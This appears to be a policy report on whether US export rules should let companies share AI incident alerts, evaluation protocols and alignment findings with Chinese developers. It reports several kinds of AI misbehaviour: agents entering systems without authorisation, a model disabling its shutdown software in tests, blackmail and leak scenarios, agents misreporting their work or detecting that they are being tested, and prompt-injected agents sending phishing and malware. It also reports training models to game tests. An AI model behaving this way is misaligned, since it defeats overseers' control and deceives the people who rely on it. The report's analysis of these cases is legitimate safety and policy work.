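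Export controls can't explain a delay like that, because Australia is a close US ally and a message that an agent entered a government portal only describes an event. Either OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, or it knew and was slow to say so. The remedy for the first problem is better monitoring, and the remedy for the second is a duty to report. A license exception provides neither, because it only permits a company to send a warning.

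Hugging Face did better partly because it disclosed the attack quickly. When a victim doesn't notice a breach, the response depends on the developer looking for it and being willing to report it. A Chinese victim would be in the same position as the Australian government, or a worse one, because a US company has more reason to hesitate before contacting Beijing.

### The US–China incident channel

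The US and Chinese governments have meanwhile agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. It grew out of Trump's visit to China in May 2026, when he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Deschide.md's *SUA şi China vor deschide un ”canal de comunicare” dedicat incidentelor AI* reported that in September, about a week before Xi's visit to Washington ended, Bessent suggested a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of incidents affecting national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described exchanges on AI during trade consultations that month. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported on 24 September that the countries had just held their first AI dialogue.

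The official texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), followed over the next two days. The White House announced on 25 September that the countries had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text, published in full in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is almost the same but uses "AI". It also schedules the next exchange for November, whereas the White House wrote "by November". Neither government's sentence on the channel defines an incident, names an office to run the channel or mentions companies.

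Bessent gave slightly more detail on 10 November, when he told an audience in New York that the countries had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to "serious incidents", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He did not define "serious", the closest his remarks came to a threshold for alerts.

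Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account doesn't mention the channel. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, but The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that China's foreign ministry gave no details or timeline. The United States had not published its account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared.

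American officials described the results more generously the next day. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must take part in any military decision made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no information on what they would be or when the countries would negotiate them. Neither announcement includes a way for one government to warn the other about an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

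The military talks between the two countries are further along, at least in public. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), published on 3 December, reports that defence officials met for two days in early November to discuss crisis communication, and that a separate group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters. The two countries are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress has been slow, partly because US officials disagree among themselves. The AI channel has no comparable published schedule of meetings or draft text. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days.

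As of early December, the governments had not publicly settled the threshold for a warning, the staff who would handle it or the part companies would play. The threshold would determine whether an incident like the Hugging Face attack led to a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which would cover the attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack might well not meet that standard. It would also be hard to fit under Bessent's September wording, unless officials treated a break-in at a private AI company as a matter of national security.

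On staffing, Triolo suggested technical specialists based in existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson thought an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders. Both suggestions are sensible, but no official in the reports above has adopted either.

### Can governments do the warning themselves?

The export rules already allow governments to warn each other, but that doesn't guarantee a warning would arrive. Alerts between companies may therefore not be the only ones that need an exception.

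If the agents had broken into a Chinese company on 11 July, American officials could not have reliably said until the 20th whether it was a US operation, because OpenAI didn't know that the agents were its own. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, raised this problem in November, writing that if agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack. A channel would at least let officials say that they were checking, which is useful in a crisis, but they couldn't use it to share facts that the developer hadn't found.

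After 20 July the channel would have depended on OpenAI telling Washington. Triolo argued that both governments first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The Australian case suggests that he is right. American developers would receive information in return only if the same requirement also worked in China.

The two kinds of alert also have different purposes. Bessent hopes the dialogue will "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". For that, a diplomat mainly needs to know what happened and whether anyone intended it. An engineer at a Chinese developer needs to know the conditions that led to the incident, its signs and the precautions to take. Officials could pass this on too, but someone in Beijing would have to recognise which developers needed it and forward it quickly. This route is also no safer than a direct alert for details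 that could help an attacker, because they would pass through the Chinese state. US officials could, however, remove those details before sending the alert.

The claim that company alerts need an exception is also too broad. Most of the invented alert could have gone to an unlisted developer without a licence, and a short version to a listed one. OpenAI could also have published the signs and precautions on 21 July, which would have given every developer 36 days' notice of them without any change to the EAR. The general advice in the alert would not have helped an attacker much, so there was little reason to keep it confidential. In the weeks before OpenAI was ready to publish, an exception would have mattered for sending listed developers the detailed configuration and the tools for detecting the behaviour.

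## Evaluation protocols: how models are tested for dangerous abilities

A developer that receives an evaluation protocol learns how to carry out a procedure, so it comes closer than an incident alert to what BIS means by technology. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), developers may add safeguards if they find strong hacking or biology skills, and may disclose the results or postpone the release if they find bad behaviour such as lying. Chinese developers face the same decisions. Bessent expects the US and Chinese governments to exchange testing practices, but some parts of a protocol reveal much more than others.

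### The parts of a protocol

In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One test simulates an attack on a company's network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes most parts of the test.

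The test simulates an attacker who already has a foothold in a small, poorly defended network and orders a model to take over the rest. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. To draw out the models' abilities, the testers allowed up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and switched off the safeguards on the closed US models. They scored each model by how many steps it completed and how often it reached the end. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps. A developer would add a threshold score at which it restricts a model or delays the release.

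| Part | What a Chinese developer would gain in safety | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Knows which harm to look for, and what usually stops an attacker | Ideas for attacks, or weak points in US infrastructure |
| Tasks | Can run the same test and compare its scores with others' | Working attack code, laboratory steps, training material |
| Elicitation method | Is less likely to underestimate its own model | Ways to get better work out of any model |
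| Scoring rule | Knows what counts as success or partial success | A ready-made reward for training, if software does the scoring |
| Threshold | Has a point at which to stop and add safeguards | Very little |
| Results | Learns what its own models may soon be able to do | Which abilities a rival has reached |

Elicitation is the hardest part to decide on, because sharing the instructions that improve safety also leaks sensitive information. Testers who get poor work out of a model will think it safer than it is. If Kimi K3's true success rate on an attack is one in ten, testers who make only three attempts have a 73 percent chance of seeing no successes, and they might then report that the model can't carry out the attack.

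### How capability leaks

Suppose a US tester finds a prompt, a set of tools or a way of using computing time that makes a model perform better, and describes it in the protocol so that the recipient's test will be as demanding as hers. The recipient's product team could then use the method for ordinary work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". Testers found the instruction valuable, and some developers now build it into their reasoning models.

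Sharing a protocol reveals more when the sender's methods are further ahead of public ones. When CAISI tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, it used an agent that comes with Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software, so a Chinese developer could already have copied that part of the method.

*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), allows a rough estimate of how much of the US lead a leaked private method could erase. CAISI rated models on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and the best US model in the comparison scored 1,260, a gap CAISI put at about eight months, or 58 points a month. If a leaked method raised DeepSeek's success rate on hacking tasks from the 32 percent measured in the evaluation to 40 percent, and all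 the tasks were equally hard, its odds of success would rise by a factor of 1.4. That is worth about 63 points, or just over a month of the US lead. The gain would be limited to hacking, and it would shrink once DeepSeek found the method itself.

Automatically scored tasks can leak capability in a different way, because a developer can train on them:

1. The sender provides a simulated environment and a program that checks whether a model has succeeded.
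2. The recipient has its own model attempt the tasks thousands of times.
3. After each success, the training software makes the behaviour that led to it more likely. This is reinforcement learning, a standard way to train models.
4. The model improves at the tasks, and probably at similar ones outside the test.

Training a model on a leaked hacking test would make it better at hacking. Bucknall and colleagues raise a similar concern when they warn that a numerical test of a dangerous ability could guide somebody who is trying to build it. Partial credit makes the problem worse, because a model that rarely finishes a 32-step attack gets little feedback from a pass-or-fail score but can learn from every extra step that earns a point. Still, one simulated network is a small amount of training material, and a capable developer can build its own, so the leak would mostly save the developer time.

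Some protocols are hazardous even if nobody trains a model on them. To grade a model's answer about making a toxin or writing attack code, somebody has to write down the correct answer. ExploitBench, the other test that the two institutes gave Kimi K3, uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and a complete answer key would contain working attacks on them. Google has presumably fixed the flaws by now, so that key would do less harm than one for new flaws.

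The Chinese state has its own weapons scientists and hackers, so it would learn little from a test designed with amateurs in mind. The greater danger is that the test passes from the developer to someone who couldn't have written it. Threat models are an exception, because they can contain information a rival government would want. Bucknall and colleagues point out that estimating the danger AI poses to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.

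### Training to pass

A developer that has the test items can also train its model to pass them. For example, it could teach the model to refuse the exact questions in a biology test without stopping it from answering reworded versions. The score would improve even though the model would be just as dangerous. This can also happen by accident if the items get into the training data.

Test designers already take precautions against this. Scale AI, a US company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, worked with CAISI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of government relations, told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on the test without being as good at the underlying skill. Scale therefore keeps the questions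 private.

CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show what a private test can add. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, the model solved 74 percent of tasks and the best US model solved 81 percent. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has not published, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and the US model 78 percent. The wider gap doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on public tests, since the two tests differ in other ways, and NIST does not accuse it of doing so. But CAISI could trust the PortBench result because DeepSeek had never seen the tasks. If an exception let Americans send such tasks to DeepSeek, the US government would lose one of its better ways of measuring what DeepSeek's models can do.

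### Tests of Chinese models

CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four US ones on 19 benchmarks. In software engineering and hacking, the best US model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tested how easily an attacker could take over an AI agent by planting instructions in the material it reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey these instructions as agents built on leading US models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. The jailbreak figures Anthropic cited come from the same evaluation.

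The test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 found a similar weakness. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, and GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu, scored 24.4 percent. The top US models averaged 76.2 percent, though the institutes did not name them (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The US models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks and the Chinese models in none. But Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder. Moonshot can learn this from the published results and start on a fix without receiving a protocol.

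These evaluations also have a political use. Lutnick, whose department includes both CAISI and BIS, said the September 2025 results showed why relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputes CAISI's later finding that US models are widening their lead over Chinese ones, because an independent index shows the gap holding fairly steady. A Chinese developer might reasonably want to repeat a US test before trusting it, but can't if the tasks are private.

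The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISI, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has since stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why. DualChem's results still came out in October, through Scale. Overall, about 30 leading models answered correctly roughly half the time, and they usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

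A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. It also has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyberspace force. Anyone who accepts the report's findings will probably want US testers to keep more of their methods secret from Chinese developers, especially Zhipu.

Chinese evaluators are doing similar work. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Its researchers tested whether the model would exceed a user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests,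 but it did so in 2 percent when explicitly told to allow shutdown. It did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in several tests, including one involving blackmail. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

Fangcun therefore already tests for some of the dangers that most worry American safety researchers. It tested DeepSeek's model through the same public interface any customer uses. A US exception could give Fangcun better methods, but only DeepSeek could grant it more access to the model. Sending test items to Fangcun may also be safer than sending them to DeepSeek, because Fangcun doesn't train the model being tested, although the US sender would have to trust it not to pass the items on.

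### What allied institutes share with each other

Governments have already had to decide how much of a protocol to share with other governments. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the British and American safety institutes should tell the other members of their international network. She proposes asking whether each kind of information could include a company's secrets, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If both answers are no, the institutes should share the information by default. If either is yes, they should keep it from the network, though they might still share it with a single trusted ally. They should decide unclear cases individually.

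Thurnherr recommends that the institutes share standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software such as Inspect, lessons about running an institute, and definitions of an AI incident. She recommends case-by-case decisions on early research, risk forecasts, detailed evaluation methods, and the results of tests on models already in use. The institutes would withhold model weights and other company secrets, access to unreleased models, and test results from before a release. They would also withhold detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, although she thinks they could share less detailed versions.

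Sharing detailed methods, including tasks and elicitation, needs a separate decision even between allies. China is not in the network, and it would be odd to give a Chinese developer automatic access to something Canada has to ask for. Thurnherr acknowledges that her categories are broad, and because there is little evidence, they depend on her judgment about what a leak would do. But Bucknall and colleagues, who consider rivals instead of allies, also treat agreed thresholds as less risky to share than evaluation methods.

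Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have tested models together several times. The United States, Britain and Singapore led a trial run in November 2024, which the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes as a proof of concept. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) covers the next exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. In July 2025 members tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber threats. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* does not list the United States among the participants. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the United States still belonged to the network in July 2026, when members completed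 their first guidance on best practice.

A joint test by institutes in Singapore and South Korea is the most useful precedent for a safety exception, because they shared a test design without sharing everything needed to run it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents handled private information in 12 routine office tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's first day. The institutes agreed on the scenarios and on the main features of the agent software and the scoring. Each then built its own test environment, partly to see whether the differences would affect the findings.

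For each task, the researchers wrote between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the agent had put a password-like key in an email. They scored success and safety separately, and left out a safety criterion if the agent did not get far enough to face the risk. Otherwise, an agent that failed to send any email would have received credit for not leaking the key. None of the three agents completed every scenario correctly and safely. Some misreported what they had done, and some behaved as though they knew the situation was a simulation.

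The test shows that a partner can build a workable test from a description. It doesn't prove that the United States and China could do the same for hacking, because Singapore and South Korea are friendly and office privacy is not a military secret.

### A threshold and a complete test suite

The network attack test provides a good example of the choice a sender would face. Suppose a US developer has written this threshold, which is invented:

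> If a model completes our simulated network attack at least twice in ten attempts, without human help and within 100 million tokens, we will not release it until safeguards reliably stop users from carrying out such attacks. An expert needs about 20 hours for this attack, so a model that can do it makes the skill available to people who lack it. An attacker can also keep trying, and at a success rate of two in ten, four attempts give a 59 percent chance of at least one success. The simulation has no active defenders, so a model that succeeds in it may still fail against a well-run company.

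The rationale is more useful to a Chinese developer than the number. From it, the developer can work out that ten attempts are too few, because a model with a true success rate of exactly 20 percent would fall below the threshold 38 percent of the time by chance. Kimi K3, with one success in ten, would fall just below the threshold, but that result can't rule out a true rate of 20 percent. A developer that publishes its model's weights, as Moonshot does, can't take them back, which is a reason to choose a lower threshold.

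The complete suite would contain copies of the 20 or so machines with their planted flaws, the agent software and prompts, the scoring program, a worked solution and perhaps transcripts of successful attacks. The recipient could start testing within days. It could also use the prompts in its products, train a model on the network, or copy the attack code from the solution. If it trained on the suite, its scores would then be of little use for measuring how dangerous its model is.

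The threshold has almost none of these problems, because it reveals little about elicitation except the token limit, and a BIS official could read it in a few minutes. That makes it a much better candidate for an exception, although the need for one is smaller. Developers already publish some thresholds in their safety frameworks, so an exception would mainly help a developer that wanted to explain its unpublished reasoning to Zhipu or another listed company. Sharing the suite might require a licence even for an unlisted company if the suite included controlled attack code.

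Without the tasks, however, the recipient doesn't know what "twice in ten attempts" means. If it tested its own model on a network with simpler flaws, the model would look dangerous too early, and on a harder network it would look safe for too long. Even identical tasks can produce different scores. CAISI's results on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token limits, according to NIST.

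The sender could solve part of this problem by also sending a description of the network and the scores of models that both sides can run. In the original test, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. A Chinese developer could build its own 32-step network and run both models on it. If Kimi K3 averaged 25 steps, the new network would be too easy, and the developer could make it harder until the scores roughly matched the original ones. The two networks might still differ in difficulty for a third model, and the work could take weeks. The approach would also suit biology less well, because the recipient would have to write its own hazardous questions and answers.

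## Alignment findings: from human feedback training to recent work

A developer can learn from a test that its model deceives users, but it needs alignment findings to learn how to stop the deception. These findings are harder to separate from ordinary AI research than incident alerts are, because a model that reliably does what people want is also a better product. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which safety researchers helped invent and which became a standard step in training commercial chatbots.

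### Training on human feedback

Paul Christiano and colleagues published a prototype of the method in 2017, using simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano later called it a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems, according to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*. Other researchers used it to train models to summarise text, and OpenAI's alignment team then applied it to GPT-3, a large model that had learned to predict the next word of internet text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

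1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a separate "reward model" to predict which answer they would prefer.
3. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make GPT-3 produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters, or weights, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When both had 175 billion, the contractors chose InstructGPT's answer 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent if GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of how to follow instructions. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3's.

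Training the large version took less than 2 percent of the computing power used for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the method did more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size, at least for the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers sent. They also warned that models that follow instructions better are easier to misuse.

In 2021, OpenAI's method for training models with human feedback would have been about the worst alignment finding for a US company to leak to a rival, because it was cheap to use and greatly improved the product. But OpenAI published the method in March 2022, about eight months before it released ChatGPT, and from then on anyone could lawfully send the paper to China.

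The training also made GPT-3 slightly worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, although the researchers found a way to recover most of the loss. An official using those tests to check the method for capability leakage might have found none.

### Did it speed up AI development?

Safety researchers disagree about how much this work accelerated AI. Some debated this in early 2023 in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong. One critic credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. As evidence that RLHF had made language models commercially viable, the critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Outsiders believed Microsoft had trained it with the next-best technique, and the critic considered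 it too badly behaved to succeed commercially.

A researcher who had worked on RLHF replied to a critic that imitating good sample conversations would have done nearly as well. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* also argues that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without help from safety research. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would add only 2 to 5 percent. The researcher estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, human-level AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic answered that the extra money was going into unusually ambitious AI research and might count three to five times as much as other spending.

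These are mostly guesses, and the Bing example depends on a rumour about how Microsoft trained the model. Another commenter noticed a problem with the defence, which is that if other people would have invented RLHF anyway, safety researchers can't take much credit for its benefits either. The reply was that doing something sooner still matters.

The same trade-off applies to sharing findings with China. If a Chinese developer would discover a method by itself within a month, sending it leaks at most a month of progress and adds at most a month of extra safety. A US company can't dismiss the leak because the recipient would soon have known anyway and still claim that sharing the method has a large safety benefit.

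### Measuring the overlap between safety and capability

A year later, in *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much safety and capability overlap. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and rescaled them so that each test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test scores on which the models differed most. This one combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score.

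Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between each safety ranking and the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 percent means the order is identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to be less safe. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
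|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people like | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite known tricks | −31.4% |
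| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study closely tracked capability. The result could depend on the formula used. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. A measure without that reward had a correlation of only 20.1 percent.

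These figures compare different models, so they don't show what happens when someone applies an alignment finding to one model. More capable models may know more true facts, but a fix for false answers wouldn't necessarily make a model more capable. For export policy, a high correlation is a reason to check a finding for leakage, but it doesn't measure how much there is.

Later studies have mostly confirmed that the answer depends on which kind of safety a test measures. *PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak relationship between general capability and how readily models behave dangerously. It measured capability by the LMArena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. Ren and colleagues had used the same leaderboard, under its older name Chatbot Arena, to measure alignment, which shows how unclear the line between capability and alignment is.

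Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared the scores of about 20 models on two knowledge tests with the models' behaviour. More knowledgeable models completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60, where 1 is perfect). But they did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), and hardly differed in resistance to jailbreaks (+0.08). When the researchers expanded the group to about 40 models, the two safety figures moved to −0.16 and +0.34, so neither is very stable. More usefully, they found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on who had built them. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that some developers know or do something that others could learn from.

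The largest of these studies, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), covers 53 models and uses the 48 of 56 initial benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own category, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests and for over-refusal (refusing harmless ones) were exceptions. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias test, correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. An official who judged a finding by the name of the benchmark it improves could therefore easily exempt a capability method.

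### Four kinds of finding

Bucknall and colleagues offer a better way to sort findings in their April 2025 paper. They ask whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or let someone do deliberate harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They apply these questions to four areas and consider verification and shared protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against trying all four. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. This mostly confirms what a developer has already stated, although an inspector in a data centre might also learn about its hardware and security. Protocols record what both sides know. Shared computers and software, by contrast, can serve almost any project,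 and some evaluations reveal elicitation methods or military secrets.

Bucknall and colleagues do not include alignment research among their four areas, but they name RLHF as a safety technique that also improved performance. Their reasoning suggests that a description of how a model fails usually leaks less than instructions for changing the model. The four kinds of finding below are ordered roughly from least leakage to most.

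Reports of failures reveal almost nothing about how to build a better model. In 2025 Lynch and colleagues published fictional scenarios in which AI agents could resort to blackmail or leak information. When Wang and colleagues ran such scenarios, Mistral-Large did one or the other in 85 percent of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1 percent. A Chinese developer that receives the scenarios learns what to look for and, from o3-mini's result, that the behaviour is avoidable.

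Sharing detection methods does little to help recipients build more capable models, but they can misuse the methods. Petri, an auditing tool from 2025, tests a model in simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. A developer that trains its model on these audits, as it could on a leaked test suite, will need a different test to tell whether the model has become safer.

The uses of tools for reading a model's internal workings are less predictable. Bucknall and colleagues cite NNsight, a software package described in 2025 that gives researchers access to the internals of models with public weights. A researcher could use it to look for signs of deception, and an engineer could use it to find out why a model writes poor code. Bucknall and colleagues worry about such dual use in research software generally, but they think any one package may add little to the many that already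 exist. These tools can also lose their value as detectors. A commenter in the RLHF debate described rewarding a model whenever a probe of its internals indicated that it was truthful. This training would improve the model's score on the probe, possibly by making the model harder to read.

Training remedies are the most likely to leak, because they change what the model does. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), an Anthropic study, provides a recent set. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train small models out of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one advanced chip. For all ten failures, the top-ranked remedy also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

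Chen and colleagues rejected any remedy that clearly lowered a model's scores for knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Export controls would need a check for gains instead, because a remedy that raised those scores would pass this one. Fixing some of the ten failures is also worth more commercially than fixing others. A company can sell an agent much more easily if it ignores hidden instructions and doesn't invent facts, but gains less from a model that no longer seeks power in a simulation. BIS could ask for the same experiment with a check for gains, ideally on programming and hacking tasks. However, the InstructGPT results show that standard tests can miss an improvement that customers notice immediately.

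### The automated researchers as a borderline case

The system that found these remedies is harder to classify than the remedies. For each failure, four agents reviewed the published research. Five more then worked in parallel, proposing methods, running them and sharing results on a leaderboard. Separate software scored the trained models, and a monitor checked the code for cheating.

Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for fixing seven failures. The agents' best remedy beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues caution that the comparison was unequal because only the agents could revise their work. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

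Nothing in that design is specific to safety. A developer could easily replace the deception benchmarks with programming benchmarks, and the agents would then search for ways to make a model write better code, though perhaps less successfully. A sensible exception would therefore cover the remedies and leave out the system, or at least any unpublished improvements to it.

In this case the distinction has no practical effect, because Chen and colleagues have put their code and benchmarks online. Anyone can send them to any Chinese developer. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers prevents such a developer from openly using Claude as the researcher, but the developer could try another model.

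### What is left for an exception to release

Most of the work in this section is also public. Desai and colleagues released all their model scores, and Ren and colleagues released their experiment code. Published information is outside the EAR, so an exception would add nothing for it. The work covered here doesn't show what share of all alignment work is public, because outsiders can't count what companies keep private.

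The RLHF debate gives some idea of what companies withhold. OpenAI had published the general method, but not the details that made it work well in a product. The commenters had to infer how it had trained its newest models from a short public index, and they weren't sure whether it had also used other techniques. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* calls for developers to disclose more about how they use RLHF.

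Chinese developers have good access to the public part. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been the most common foreign partner for US researchers on AI safety papers since 2017, although Americans write most such papers without foreign co-authors. Chen and colleagues also tested their automated researchers on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and on GLM-4-32B, an older model from Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, and reduced all ten failures in both models. Published alignment methods can therefore work on Chinese models, but these tests don't show whether Alibaba or Zhipu has adopted them.

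The behaviour of Chinese models is indirect evidence that Chinese companies have used alignment findings. Wang and colleagues measured how much of a harmful task each model would carry out, on a scale where 1 is safest. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.61 and Qwen-2.5-72B scored 0.60, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (0.60) and better than GPT-4o (0.47). A failed attempt counts as safe, so a less skilled model gets some undeserved credit. The scores still suggest that both Chinese companies had trained their models to refuse some harmful requests, though the US government's jailbreak test of a DeepSeek model, mentioned earlier, suggests that this training is easy to get around.

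Among alignment findings, better defences against jailbreaks may be the best candidate for an exception. Resistance to jailbreaks has had little consistent relationship with capability, and Americans would benefit if Chinese models stopped helping hackers. The benefit would be smaller for models with public weights, because users can often train the safeguards away. A US company might also keep its defences secret because it sees them as a selling point.

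That last problem affects most alignment findings. If a method improves a product, the company that owns it has a commercial reason to keep it from all competitors, American as well as Chinese. Companies can usually publish methods that have no commercial value. An exception would therefore let companies share little beyond findings that are too dangerous to publish, such as a weakness in monitoring software.

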